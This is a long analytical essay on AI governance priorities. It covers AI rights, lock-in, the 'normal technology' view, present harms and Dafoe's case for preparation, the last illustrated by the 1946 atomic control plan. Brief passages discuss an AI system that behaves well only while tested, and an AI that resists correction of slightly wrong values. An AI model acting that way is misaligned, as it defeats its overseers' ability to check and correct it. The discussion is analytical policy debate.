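The best-known opponent of AI rights is Pope Leo XIV. In a speech to a meeting about AI at the Vatican on 30 October, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he described machines as "tools, not persons" and said they have no bodies and feel neither joy nor pain. He warned that granting them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was in the audience and endorsed all of the speech's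 main points, reprints the English text quoted here in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

His warning about responsibility doesn't depend on his view of machine experience. Suppose an AI financial adviser loses a customer's savings, and the law treats the adviser as a person. The customer can sue it, but it may own nothing, and the company that built it can say it acted on its own. This would be equally unfair to the customer whether or not the adviser had feelings.

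Legal personhood and moral status are different, though. Companies are legal persons but feel nothing, and cruelty laws protect animals that aren't legal persons. A government could therefore ban the mistreatment of AI systems and still hold the owners responsible for what the systems do. That would deal with Leo XIV's legal worry. It wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks owning a mind is wrong, but a government could ban cruelty without settling that question.

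### What companies have done

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* asks AI companies to acknowledge AI welfare as an issue, start assessing their systems for consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. It also recommends that each company appoint an AI welfare officer. None of these steps gives AI systems property or voting rights, so a company that followed the advice and later found that its models felt nothing would have wasted only a few salaries.

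Anthropic has done more about AI welfare than other companies. Kyle Fish, who co-wrote the report, works there, and in August 2025 MacAskill was urging other companies to follow its example in creating jobs focused on AI welfare. In the same month Anthropic let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. That November it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This is a sensible precaution, because a company that has deleted a model can't do much if it later decides it treated the model badly.

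These measures are voluntary, and the company that adopted them sells the systems, so it has a financial interest in what its welfare researchers conclude. The measures also concern only how a system is treated. MacAskill complains that there has been much less discussion of whether AI systems should own property, receive pay or vote, and he doesn't claim to know the answers. The options range from people owning every digital being for ever to digital beings having equal rights and soon outvoting everybody else. Neither extreme seems attractive, and he thinks even preliminary work on the options in between could be very valuable.

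### Preventing a bad lock-in or choosing a good one

Garfinkel's doubt about what to fix is a strong objection to choosing a constitution for the next thousand years, because that requires knowing what people, and perhaps AI systems, will need in conditions that nobody can picture. It is a fairly weak objection to stopping a sadistic dictator from ruling forever, since we need to know only that this would be terrible. Even preventing a bad lock-in can go wrong, because the next dictator might be worse, but that is true of most political action.

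Making laws temporary is one way to prevent lock-in. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". *How to Make the Future Better* suggests time limits for decisions we aren't yet wise enough to make, including those about AI rights. It gives Intelsat, an international project to build the first global network of communications satellites, as a successful example. Governments founded Intelsat under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first terms were temporary. A ban on AI owning property could likewise expire every twenty years unless legislators renewed it.

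However, while legislators put off deciding the status of AI systems, companies go on owning them, and that practice becomes more entrenched. Delay creates the same problem in space, on a larger scale. Almost all the resources anyone will ever use are beyond the solar system, and MacAskill expects whoever reaches them first to keep them unless governments agree on something better. He thinks holding a star system may be far easier than capturing one, so the first division could last indefinitely. He suggests adding a clause to new space laws that makes any claim beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Hardly anyone would object today, because the matter seems so remote.

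Preventing extinction can also conflict with preventing lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent worse. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the world government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. The example stipulates the 5 per cent, which would be the hardest number to know. Officials facing a real threat could estimate the risk from terrorists within some range, whereas the 5 per cent would be a guess about effects over thousands of years. They would need to be very sure of it before choosing to leave the risk of extinction in place.

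MacAskill wants us to aim for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions after careful thought. He prefers this to committing to a detailed vision of the ideal society. Forethought doesn't say in much detail how to reach viatopia. But viatopia is a better goal for people who know as little as we do, and much of the work towards it is familiar, such as preventing coups and keeping power divided.

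For technical researchers, keeping options open means building corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, while steering means building value-aligned AI, which tries to do good and may refuse an order or argue with its user. MacAskill wants more work on value alignment, partly because leaders will rely on AI advice and honest advice would serve them better than flattery. If AI did take over, its values would also determine whether the result was worthless or fairly good. He admits that the two aims can conflict. An AI that has slightly wrong values and strongly resists changes to them is itself a form of lock-in, so someone who shares Garfinkel's doubts should put corrigibility first, as long as no single person has the power to make the corrections.

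Researchers can also improve the evidence about whether AI systems have interests. A legislator deciding whether to renew a twenty-year law in 2046 will need better evidence than a chatbot's own account of its feelings. Some of that evidence will come from comparing new models with old ones, which is possible only if companies keep the old models and let outsiders study them.

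## AI as an ordinary technology with ordinary harms

A regulator who has to decide this year whether hospitals may use an AI system can't do much with arguments about the next thousand years, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think regulators don't need such arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and predict that it will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and give the accident argument very little weight, but they still want a lot of AI policy.

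### Methods, applications and adoption

The forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* rests on separating three things that people often confuse. AI methods give computers new abilities, applications are products that use those abilities, and adoption is people and organisations changing how they work to use the products. Narayanan's slides of the same name use programming as an example. A language model is a method, a code editor with AI built in is an application, and adoption begins when individuals use it to make simple apps. Methods can improve very fast while applications and adoption lag years behind.

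Safety is one reason for the lag. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Mistakes like this are hard to catch in complicated models. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

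Organisations also change slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they had to redesign their buildings around production lines and hire and train people differently. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI systems can also improve at some skills only through practice in the real world, where mistakes can do harm. AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, whereas driverless cars took more than two decades to develop.

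### Four risks, seen this way

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. If they are right, controlling AI is a fairly familiar engineering problem. Operators can audit a system before they use it, monitor it afterwards, give it access only to what its task requires, and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading in a stock market crash. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a growing share of human work to be this kind of supervision.

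Kapoor and Narayanan want the companies that build and use AI to be responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation where market incentives don't discourage carelessness. They cite driverless cars as a case where the market rewarded caution. Waymo, the most cautious of four leading companies, did best. Cruise lost its licence and was due to close, and Uber had to sell the unit whose car killed Elaine Herzberg. Four companies are a small sample, though, and careless companies have done well in other industries. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves offer social media as a counterexample. It is hard to prove that a social media company's algorithm caused a particular harm, so the company's reputation suffers less.

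"AI as Normal Technology" treats races between companies to cut corners on safety as an old problem with known remedies. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies raced this way until regulators made them bear the costs of their own carelessness. The paper also expresses little concern about races between countries, because a country that lets its hospitals use bad AI mostly hurts its own patients. But it explicitly excludes military AI, so this reasoning does not extend to missile launchers and submarines.

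To limit misuse, "AI as Normal Technology" recommends relying less on training models to refuse and more on defences outside the model, such as email filters and browsers that block malicious websites. A persuasive email to an employee could be marketing or an attempt to steal a password, and the model writing it often lacks the information to distinguish them.

They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations settled whether it would. They also think the paperclip machine would never be put in charge of a factory. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them instead, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting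 it with anything important.

This is Garfinkel's argument from gradual progress, applied to how organisations buy technology. It has the same gap, because a system that behaves well only while people are testing it will pass one test after another. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that deception is an engineering problem and that developers have an advantage because they can look inside the system. But in 2026 METR's reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a risk is speculative, that is also a reason to investigate it, as the astronomers did, and much of the work of investigating AI risks is AI safety research.

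### Resilience or restriction

Since nobody knows which view of AI is right, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit and recover from harm, whatever its cause. The alternative, which they call nonproliferation, is to restrict who can have powerful AI.

For example, a government that favoured resilience could protect hospitals from hackers by paying for AI-assisted security tests of their networks and rewarding people who report flaws. This would help against all attackers, including those who don't use AI. A government that favoured restriction could instead ban companies from publishing the weights of models that are good at hacking. The ban would protect all hospitals at once, even those that never fix their security flaws, but only until someone leaked such a model or trained a new one abroad.

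In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan compared such bans with America's attempts to control encryption in the 1990s. The government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later policy changes undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Restrictions on nuclear weapons have worked better, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they thought publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions also leave fewer companies in control of AI, which matters to anyone worried about coups.

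The essay accepts that testing models before release could give defenders a few more months, which can still be valuable if they use them. It also admits that American governments are bad at the patient work resilience requires, such as passing laws, funding them and getting agencies to cooperate. Relying on that work alone seems unwise in biology, where defence is slow. An unnecessary licensing law is also easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model, because a government can repeal the law and nobody can recall the model.

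Much of what "AI as Normal Technology" recommends would help whether or not AI turns out to be normal, including reporting rules for AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and more research on risks.

### The forecast meets 2026

AI methods kept improving quickly in 2026, as the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests showed. In May, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that toy operating systems are common student projects, and that Google hadn't reported checking whether the agents had copied existing code. They still counted it as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods almost on their own. This is only limited evidence against the normal-technology view, because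 Kapoor and Narayanan had already granted that methods were advancing rapidly and would probably keep improving.

The economy had changed much less. That spring, the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepted that they had been right about jobs so far, because economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5 per cent.

Programming shows how AI's abilities can improve faster than the benefits people get from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team takes ten days to produce a new feature, including four days to write the code. Even if AI writes the code instantly, the feature still takes six days, because people have to decide what to build, check that it works and explain it to customers. The team can therefore release at most about two-thirds more features in the same time.

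Software is also one of the easiest fields in which to adopt AI, and hospitals will probably be slower. But none of this shows how long the delay will last. The team may find ways to shorten the other six days, just as factory owners eventually redesigned their buildings.

Slow adoption is also reassuring about only some risks. A criminal doesn't need to retrain a workforce before using a new hacking tool, as the attacks of autumn 2026 showed, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument about jobs doesn't apply to misuse. An AI company can likewise use a new model for its own research long before any hospital buys it. Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that even self-improving AI wouldn't be an exception to the usual pattern. He and Kapoor had been less certain in their newsletter, where they accepted that they could be wrong about self-improvement and called for early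 warning of it.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, objects that a technology isn't normal just because its effects are gradual at first. That seems right. Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that economic change lags behind what AI can do, but offers much less support for the claim that people will stay in control.

### Harms that need no forecast

Governments have good reasons to regulate AI even if this dispute is never settled. As a reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell points out, Kapoor and Narayanan's case against drastic safety laws doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Work on present harms also doesn't need to have lasting effects to be worth doing. A law that stopped steamboat boilers from exploding was worth having in the nineteenth century, whether or not it makes any difference today.

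Like the sepsis tool, a chatbot can be an unsafe product, because it can give people wrong information. New York City launched one that told businesses to break the law. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, studied language models during elections in Germany and Switzerland. Müller and Spielkamp report in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that it found the models' safeguards against election misinformation didn't effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, the voter may lose the chance to vote, and correcting the answer afterwards won't restore it.

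Effects on children are harder to establish. If children who used AI companions turned out to be lonelier than others, the companions might be the cause, or lonely children might be more likely to want them. A regulator could reasonably require companies to study this before marketing companions to ten-year-olds.

Discrimination may get worse when many organisations use the same AI system. Suppose a prejudiced manager turns down a qualified applicant. She can apply to nine other companies, and most of their managers may be fair. If all ten companies use one screening model with the same bias, she may be turned down ten times without learning why. An auditor who could test the model would help her more than lawyers writing to individual managers.

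Technical researchers already do a lot of work on problems like these. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks they addressed into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. Others dealt with deliberate attempts to fool a model, learning systems that try dangerous actions, and the difficulty of monitoring what a system does. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that tying AI safety to extinction puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the extinction argument resist useful safety measures.

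The review shows that a large body of safety research doesn't depend on the accident argument, but it is a poor guide to how much of the field that research makes up. The search ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and all the online forums where people discuss existential risk. The search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which was bound to bring in many papers on noisy data, though the reviewers required each paper to state a need for safe AI.

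Some of this research helps with both kinds of worry. A method that detects when a model gets inputs unlike its training data could warn a doctor that a sepsis tool doesn't suit her patients, or a developer that an AI agent is in a situation nobody tested. Other research helps only with ordinary harms. For example, making a classifier more accurate on blurry photographs doesn't help us tell whether a more advanced system is hiding its aims.

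### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. A reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asked why we shouldn't care about both. Swoboda and colleagues doubt several causal claims behind the editorial's complaint. For instance, critics say that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear.

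Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep style from affecting the results. Participants then rated various risks, including how likely and how serious they were.

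The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This is the study's best evidence that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. In that experiment, all the groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

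This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget about discrimination. But a survey respondent can rate both risks nine out of ten, whereas a foundation can't give the same $10 million to two organisations, and a legislative committee has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effects of years of lobbying. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed discrimination, fraud and privacy when extinction was much in the news. This is weak evidence against distraction, because nobody knows what the order would have contained if extinction had received less attention.

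AlgorithmWatch worries about money and political access. Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks. They object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because the debate then shifts to how to align it, away from which systems people want. They also object to multiplying a guessed probability by an almost infinite number of future lives, since no violation of a living person's rights can outweigh the result. They think companies like this reasoning because it directs attention to risks that don't threaten their present business.

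As evidence of influence, they cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, and a fellow it placed with a senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. This shows that people worried about extinction have had money and access, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination, since the same donors might have spent it on pandemics. The claim about business is also too simple, because some AI companies opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill, which was largely about catastrophic risks.

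Their objection to multiplying by future lives is stronger, but it applies only to some of the arguments for AI safety. Shulman and Thornley counted only people alive now in their calculation and still favoured spending billions. Müller and Spielkamp would reply that the probabilities in that calculation are guesses too, and Kapoor and Narayanan would agree. But a government that refuses to guess still has to decide how much to spend, and even spending nothing assumes something about the size of the risk.

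### Why AI and not malaria?

Present harms can justify inspectors, product tests and a good deal of research. It is much harder to justify making AI a top priority for someone who could work on anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor could spend $1 million either on product tests that result in 200,000 voters getting the right registration deadline or on mosquito nets that prevent 200 deaths. To prefer the tests, the donor would have to think that giving 1,000 voters the right deadline matters more than preventing one death, which would be an unusual view.

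A government can require companies to test their own products without cutting its malaria budget, so it doesn't face quite the same choice as a donor. Citizens can also reasonably expect protection from discrimination, even when the money could do more good elsewhere. And some people's skills are far more useful in AI than in medicine. But these reasons don't apply to the donor, or to a student who could train for either field.

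AI makes some older problems worse, but that doesn't strengthen the case for AI-specific work. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, but they warn against calling such dangers AI risks and then favouring AI-specific remedies. Screening DNA orders, for example, works whether or not the buyer used AI.

The more AI resembles an ordinary technology, the stronger the objection that money spent on AI safety and governance would do more good elsewhere. Cities that were wiring their houses in 1900 needed electrical codes, and the inspectors who enforced them saved lives. But a philanthropist in one of those cities would probably have saved more lives by paying for clean water.

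## Preparing without knowing the risk: the 1946 plan for atomic energy

The philanthropist of 1900 could at least see how people died of bad wiring and dirty water. People deciding what to do about AI are guessing at most of the dangers, and accepting any of the cases made so far means betting on a particular one. In his 2020 essay, Dafoe argued that since nobody knows which danger will matter most, the field should train people who can help with whichever one arrives. He was then running the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group at Oxford, so he was partly making the case for organisations like his own.

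### Three pictures of advanced AI

Dafoe describes three ways of picturing advanced AI. The first is the single superintelligent agent of the classic accident argument. The second is an ecology of many systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies. Robin Hanson has imagined such a world, in which machine minds push people out of the economy without any single moment of takeover. The third, which most economists and officials prefer, is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity. In this picture, even fairly mundane AI could make repression easier, reduce workers' share of income or weaken nuclear deterrence.

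These pictures imply different priorities. If superintelligence is likely to emerge suddenly and soon, the priority is ensuring that the few groups that might build it have the safety expertise and culture to do it well. In the other two pictures, the danger may be just as great, but it is spread over many more situations, and existing institutions have more influence on the outcome. The field then needs people who understand arms control, competition law and many other subjects. Dafoe compares some of this work to discouraging smoking, which can do more about cancer than chemotherapy.

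He gives weight to all three pictures, so he wants a broad portfolio of work. He compares the field he wants to a "Metropolis" with close links to computer science, social science and government, rather than an isolated "Island". Someone who thinks the accident argument is weak would assign fewer people to work based on the first picture but could accept the rest of his advice.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a portfolio, though. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, who think superintelligence is twice as likely to matter as either alternative. If every researcher achieved the same amount, all 100 should work on superintelligence. Spreading them out makes sense only if the hundredth person on that problem would achieve less than half as much as the first person on another, which is probably true in a young field. Some work also helps in more than one scenario, since a way to check what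 AI a rival is running would be useful for both arms control and safety. But Dafoe admits that choosing gets harder once nearly every subject has some claim to attention.

### Papers, people and the 80 per cent

In his account, research first produces assets, which may later help a chief executive, general or diplomat make an important decision well. These assets can be written answers, but also competent advisers, a shared understanding of the risks, and the credibility and connections that get experts a hearing.

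Dafoe calls the usual view of research the "product model", in which funders pay for answers. It suits vaccine research, where the product is known. He gives two estimates for AI research, neither based on a calculation. He guesses that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than answers. He thinks written results matter more in technical safety research, but still account for less than half of its value.

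He estimates that a governance paper no decision-maker ever uses could still have delivered four-fifths of its value, because the person who wrote it learned something and may later advise a minister. He still thinks researchers should try to write good papers, since that is how they become competent and earn respect. Similarly, governments fund the best proposals in basic science, but they do so partly in the hope of gaining a supply of trained scientists.

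Dafoe's main example is international control of AI. He thinks any detailed plan written years in advance is almost certain to fail, because it will get the technology or the politics wrong. But he also quotes Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". He draws his evidence from the history of the atomic bomb.

### From Bohr to Baruch

H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would have to control them. Dafoe and the historian Waqar Zaidi later wrote a longer history of what followed, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). It describes several attempts to prepare before the public knew that the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Bohr left their meeting thinking he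 had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, senior officials in American wartime science, warned that the American and British lead would last only three or four years. They proposed sharing scientific information and allowing international inspections. Their forecast was good, since the first Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one.

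In January 1946 the secretary of state set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee asked five consultants for a plan for atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, taught the others the physics and drafted much of the plan. They finished it in March, and it became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*).

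The consultants thought inspections alone would never stop a country from cheating. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and do all the work that could lead to a bomb, while countries ran their own power stations. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the agreement collapsed.

President Truman then asked Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and changed it. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his own plan.

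| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who mines the uranium? | The international authority | Private industry, under supervision | Not a focus |
| Who punishes cheats? | Left open | The UN, with no country able to veto it | Each country, under its own laws |
| When does America give up its bombs? | At the end of a series of stages | After the controls are in place | Within three months |

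Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, which would have revealed Soviet secrets before the United States had given anything up. Neither side changed its position much over the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 31 December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it was never adopted. The two countries had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

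### How far preparation helped

The consultants had less than ten weeks, but Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces the basic philosophy of their report to what Bush and Conant had written in 1944. So early thinking produced a serious plan when a government suddenly wanted one, as Dafoe's model predicts.

The experts also made a bad mistake by basing their plan on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which meant adding something that would make it useless for bombs but still good for power stations. Other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the report was public, and it never worked. Oppenheimer's colleagues depended on him for the physics, so the mistake shows the danger of relying on a few trusted people.

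The experts' greater problem was access. Truman disliked Oppenheimer from their first private meeting, later called him a "cry-baby scientist", and kept him away from policy. He chose Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and Baruch picked friends who knew little about atomic energy as his advisers. Baruch then made abolishing the veto his central demand. He ignored good advice from Acheson and others, who pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty the rest could go to war with it whatever the Security Council's rules were.

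Dafoe concludes that experts need trusted access to the people who hold power "in the room". Such access would have helped with the veto, but it probably wouldn't have produced an agreement. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had already started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on documents from Stalin's files, quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

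The Soviet delegation also had a scientist advising it, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. According to the Wilson Center, he warned in October 1946 that his country appeared to oppose all inspection. Soon afterwards Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and the Soviet proposals began to mention inspectors. Skobel'tsyn's advice seems to have improved the Soviet argument without changing what Stalin wanted.

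Zaidi and Dafoe accept that there were more than enough obstacles to make the talks fail. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a way of choosing targets. They conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking probably wouldn't have saved the talks, which is much less encouraging than the conclusion of Dafoe's essay. Some observers think the Soviets might have been more open to the original report. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes them as cautiously interested, but their crash programme suggests that the interest was limited.

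One failure doesn't prove that preparation is pointless. Suppose good preparation raises the chance of such an agreement from 2 to 4 per cent. Attempts would still fail 96 times in 100, but with a nuclear arms race at stake, the preparation could easily be worth the money. However, attempts would fail almost as often if the preparation were useless, so we can't tell from one failure whether it helped.

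Some of the work proved useful later. In 1957 governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, a weaker version of the authority the consultants had wanted. Summerscales explains that Soviet leaders resisted foreign inspectors for decades, until satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling made it possible to monitor nuclear activity from a distance. Those tools are products in Dafoe's sense. This history gives technical researchers a reason to invent ways to verify an AI agreement before anyone has negotiated one.

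### What the field has to show since 2020

Some of GovAI's people did reach positions where they could influence decisions about AI. The clearest example is Jade Leung, who helped found the group and later led governance work at OpenAI, according to her GovAI profile (*Jade Leung*). She then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in setting up the institute. She stepped back from both full-time jobs in September for personal reasons but stayed on as the institute's vice-chair.

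Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and that other countries' institutes use its free testing software. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind in 2021. He told 80,000 Hours that his team's work there led to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's approach to managing extreme risks from its most capable models. Garfinkel, whose doubts about the accident argument began this discussion, now runs GovAI.

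The evidence of influence on laws is weaker. In a job advert, GovAI (2026) mentions alumni, staff and affiliates with experience in the US Senate, the Commerce Department and the National Security Council, but working in the Senate doesn't show that anyone changed a bill. Leung also co-wrote a paper on regulating the most capable models. Yet three years after its creation, the institute she helped build still had no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

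That weakness mattered in September 2026, when the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. Leung was still the prime minister's adviser when the news broke, but as in 1946, advising one government gave an expert little say over another.

Nobody knows how much of the record would exist without the early field. Britain founded its institute a year after ChatGPT appeared, when governments were paying attention to AI, and it could have hired people from elsewhere. Its interim director in mid-2026, for example, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The early field probably made the institute better and got it working sooner, but it isn't responsible for everything the institute has done.

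### Can preparation justify anything?

If four-fifths of the value of research doesn't appear in the research itself, almost any workshop or fellowship can count as a success. A community could lose every argument about AI risk and still say it was building expertise. This reasoning clearly leaves room for what Garfinkel called justification drift.

Dafoe would reply that good papers remain the best way to build competence, so funders can still judge people by their work. Funders can also ask a programme to name in advance the kinds of decision it expects its graduates to help with, then check five years later whether they did. The programme could also compare its graduates with applicants it narrowly rejected. If both groups ended up in similar jobs, the programme was probably choosing talented people and not adding much. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the Senate and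 the AI Security Institute among its alumni's destinations, but a list of destinations can't show whether alumni would have found similar jobs without GovAI.

Dafoe also expected written answers to become more valuable as problems became urgent and specific, and many problems now are. Officials need to know how to review a company's risk report, or what an inspector should look for in a data centre. A researcher who can answer such questions has less excuse for offering only general wisdom. However accurate the 80 per cent estimate was in 2020, it should probably be lower today.

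### Who the experts work for

Dafoe and Leung both went from GovAI to AI companies. Dafoe had been informally advising DeepMind's founders, and thought he would have more influence if he saw their decisions from the inside. He also thinks it is worth helping leaders who are wise and careful about safety, and counts DeepMind's founders among them. He may be right, but he now works for them. When the best jobs in a field are at the companies it studies, its researchers will find it harder to conclude that one of those companies should stop what it is doing.

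Keeping everyone out of the companies would be a mistake, since outsiders often don't know enough to ask the right questions. People also move from companies into government, as Leung did when she left OpenAI. The 1946 case suggests that preventing anyone from monopolizing information is more important. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, persuaded American officials that their nuclear monopoly would last for many years. Dafoe points out that he could do this because he controlled what they knew about weapons and uranium supplies. Officials who could test AI models themselves would depend less on someone like Groves, which is a good reason to give the British institute a legal right to see the models.

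### Expertise that goes out of date

An adviser who learned about AI in 2020 and then stopped would be of little help now. If 15 per cent of someone's technical knowledge becomes useless each year, only 44 per cent is left after five years. Knowledge of how treaties work or how a ministry makes decisions lasts longer. If 3 per cent of it becomes useless each year, 86 per cent is left after five years. This favours training in law and diplomacy for people who expect to wait a long time before they are needed, provided they can consult someone with current technical knowledge.

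Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants had thought about the same problem, and insisted that their authority do its own research at the forefront of atomic science, because an agency that only enforced rules wouldn't recognise new dangers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the AI Security Institute can no longer count on seeing every new model first. They similarly want it to develop ways of verifying AI systems and tracing what AI agents do. That work would keep the knowledge of the people doing it up to date, and its results would be useful even if the crisis they were preparing for never came.

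## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight reasons for the work support different jobs, such as auditing models, negotiating treaties and studying AI welfare, and one person can't do them all at once. The reasons differ most in how good the evidence is and how long the harm would last.

| Reason for the work | Needs misaligned AI? | Needs longtermism? | Would the harm last? | How good is the evidence? | Specific work now? |
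|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents (a small chance of catastrophe) | Yes | No | Yes | Real but limited failures, no reliable estimate of the risk | Yes |
| Races and war | No | No | Only after a very large war | Good for car crashes, disputed for nuclear deterrence | Some |
| Misuse | No | No | Rarely, though a pandemic might | Good for cyberattacks, mixed for biology | Yes |
| Coups | No | No | Perhaps, if AI keeps the regime in power | Some of the conditions exist, no known attempt | Yes |
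| Gradual loss of influence | In some versions | No | Probably | Mostly theory | A little |
| Lasting decisions | No | Mostly | Yes, by definition | Almost all theory | Some |
| Ordinary harms | No | No | Rarely | Good | Yes |
| Preparation | No | No | Depends on the danger | Mixed | Yes |

Only the accident case depends entirely on AI being misaligned, so most of the reasons for the work still hold if the accident argument fails. But the evidence is strongest for temporary harms, such as data breaches and faulty products, and weakest for harms that might be permanent. No single case offers a longtermist good evidence, lasting effects and something specific to do. The accident case may still come closest, so a longtermist may not find a better one to replace it.

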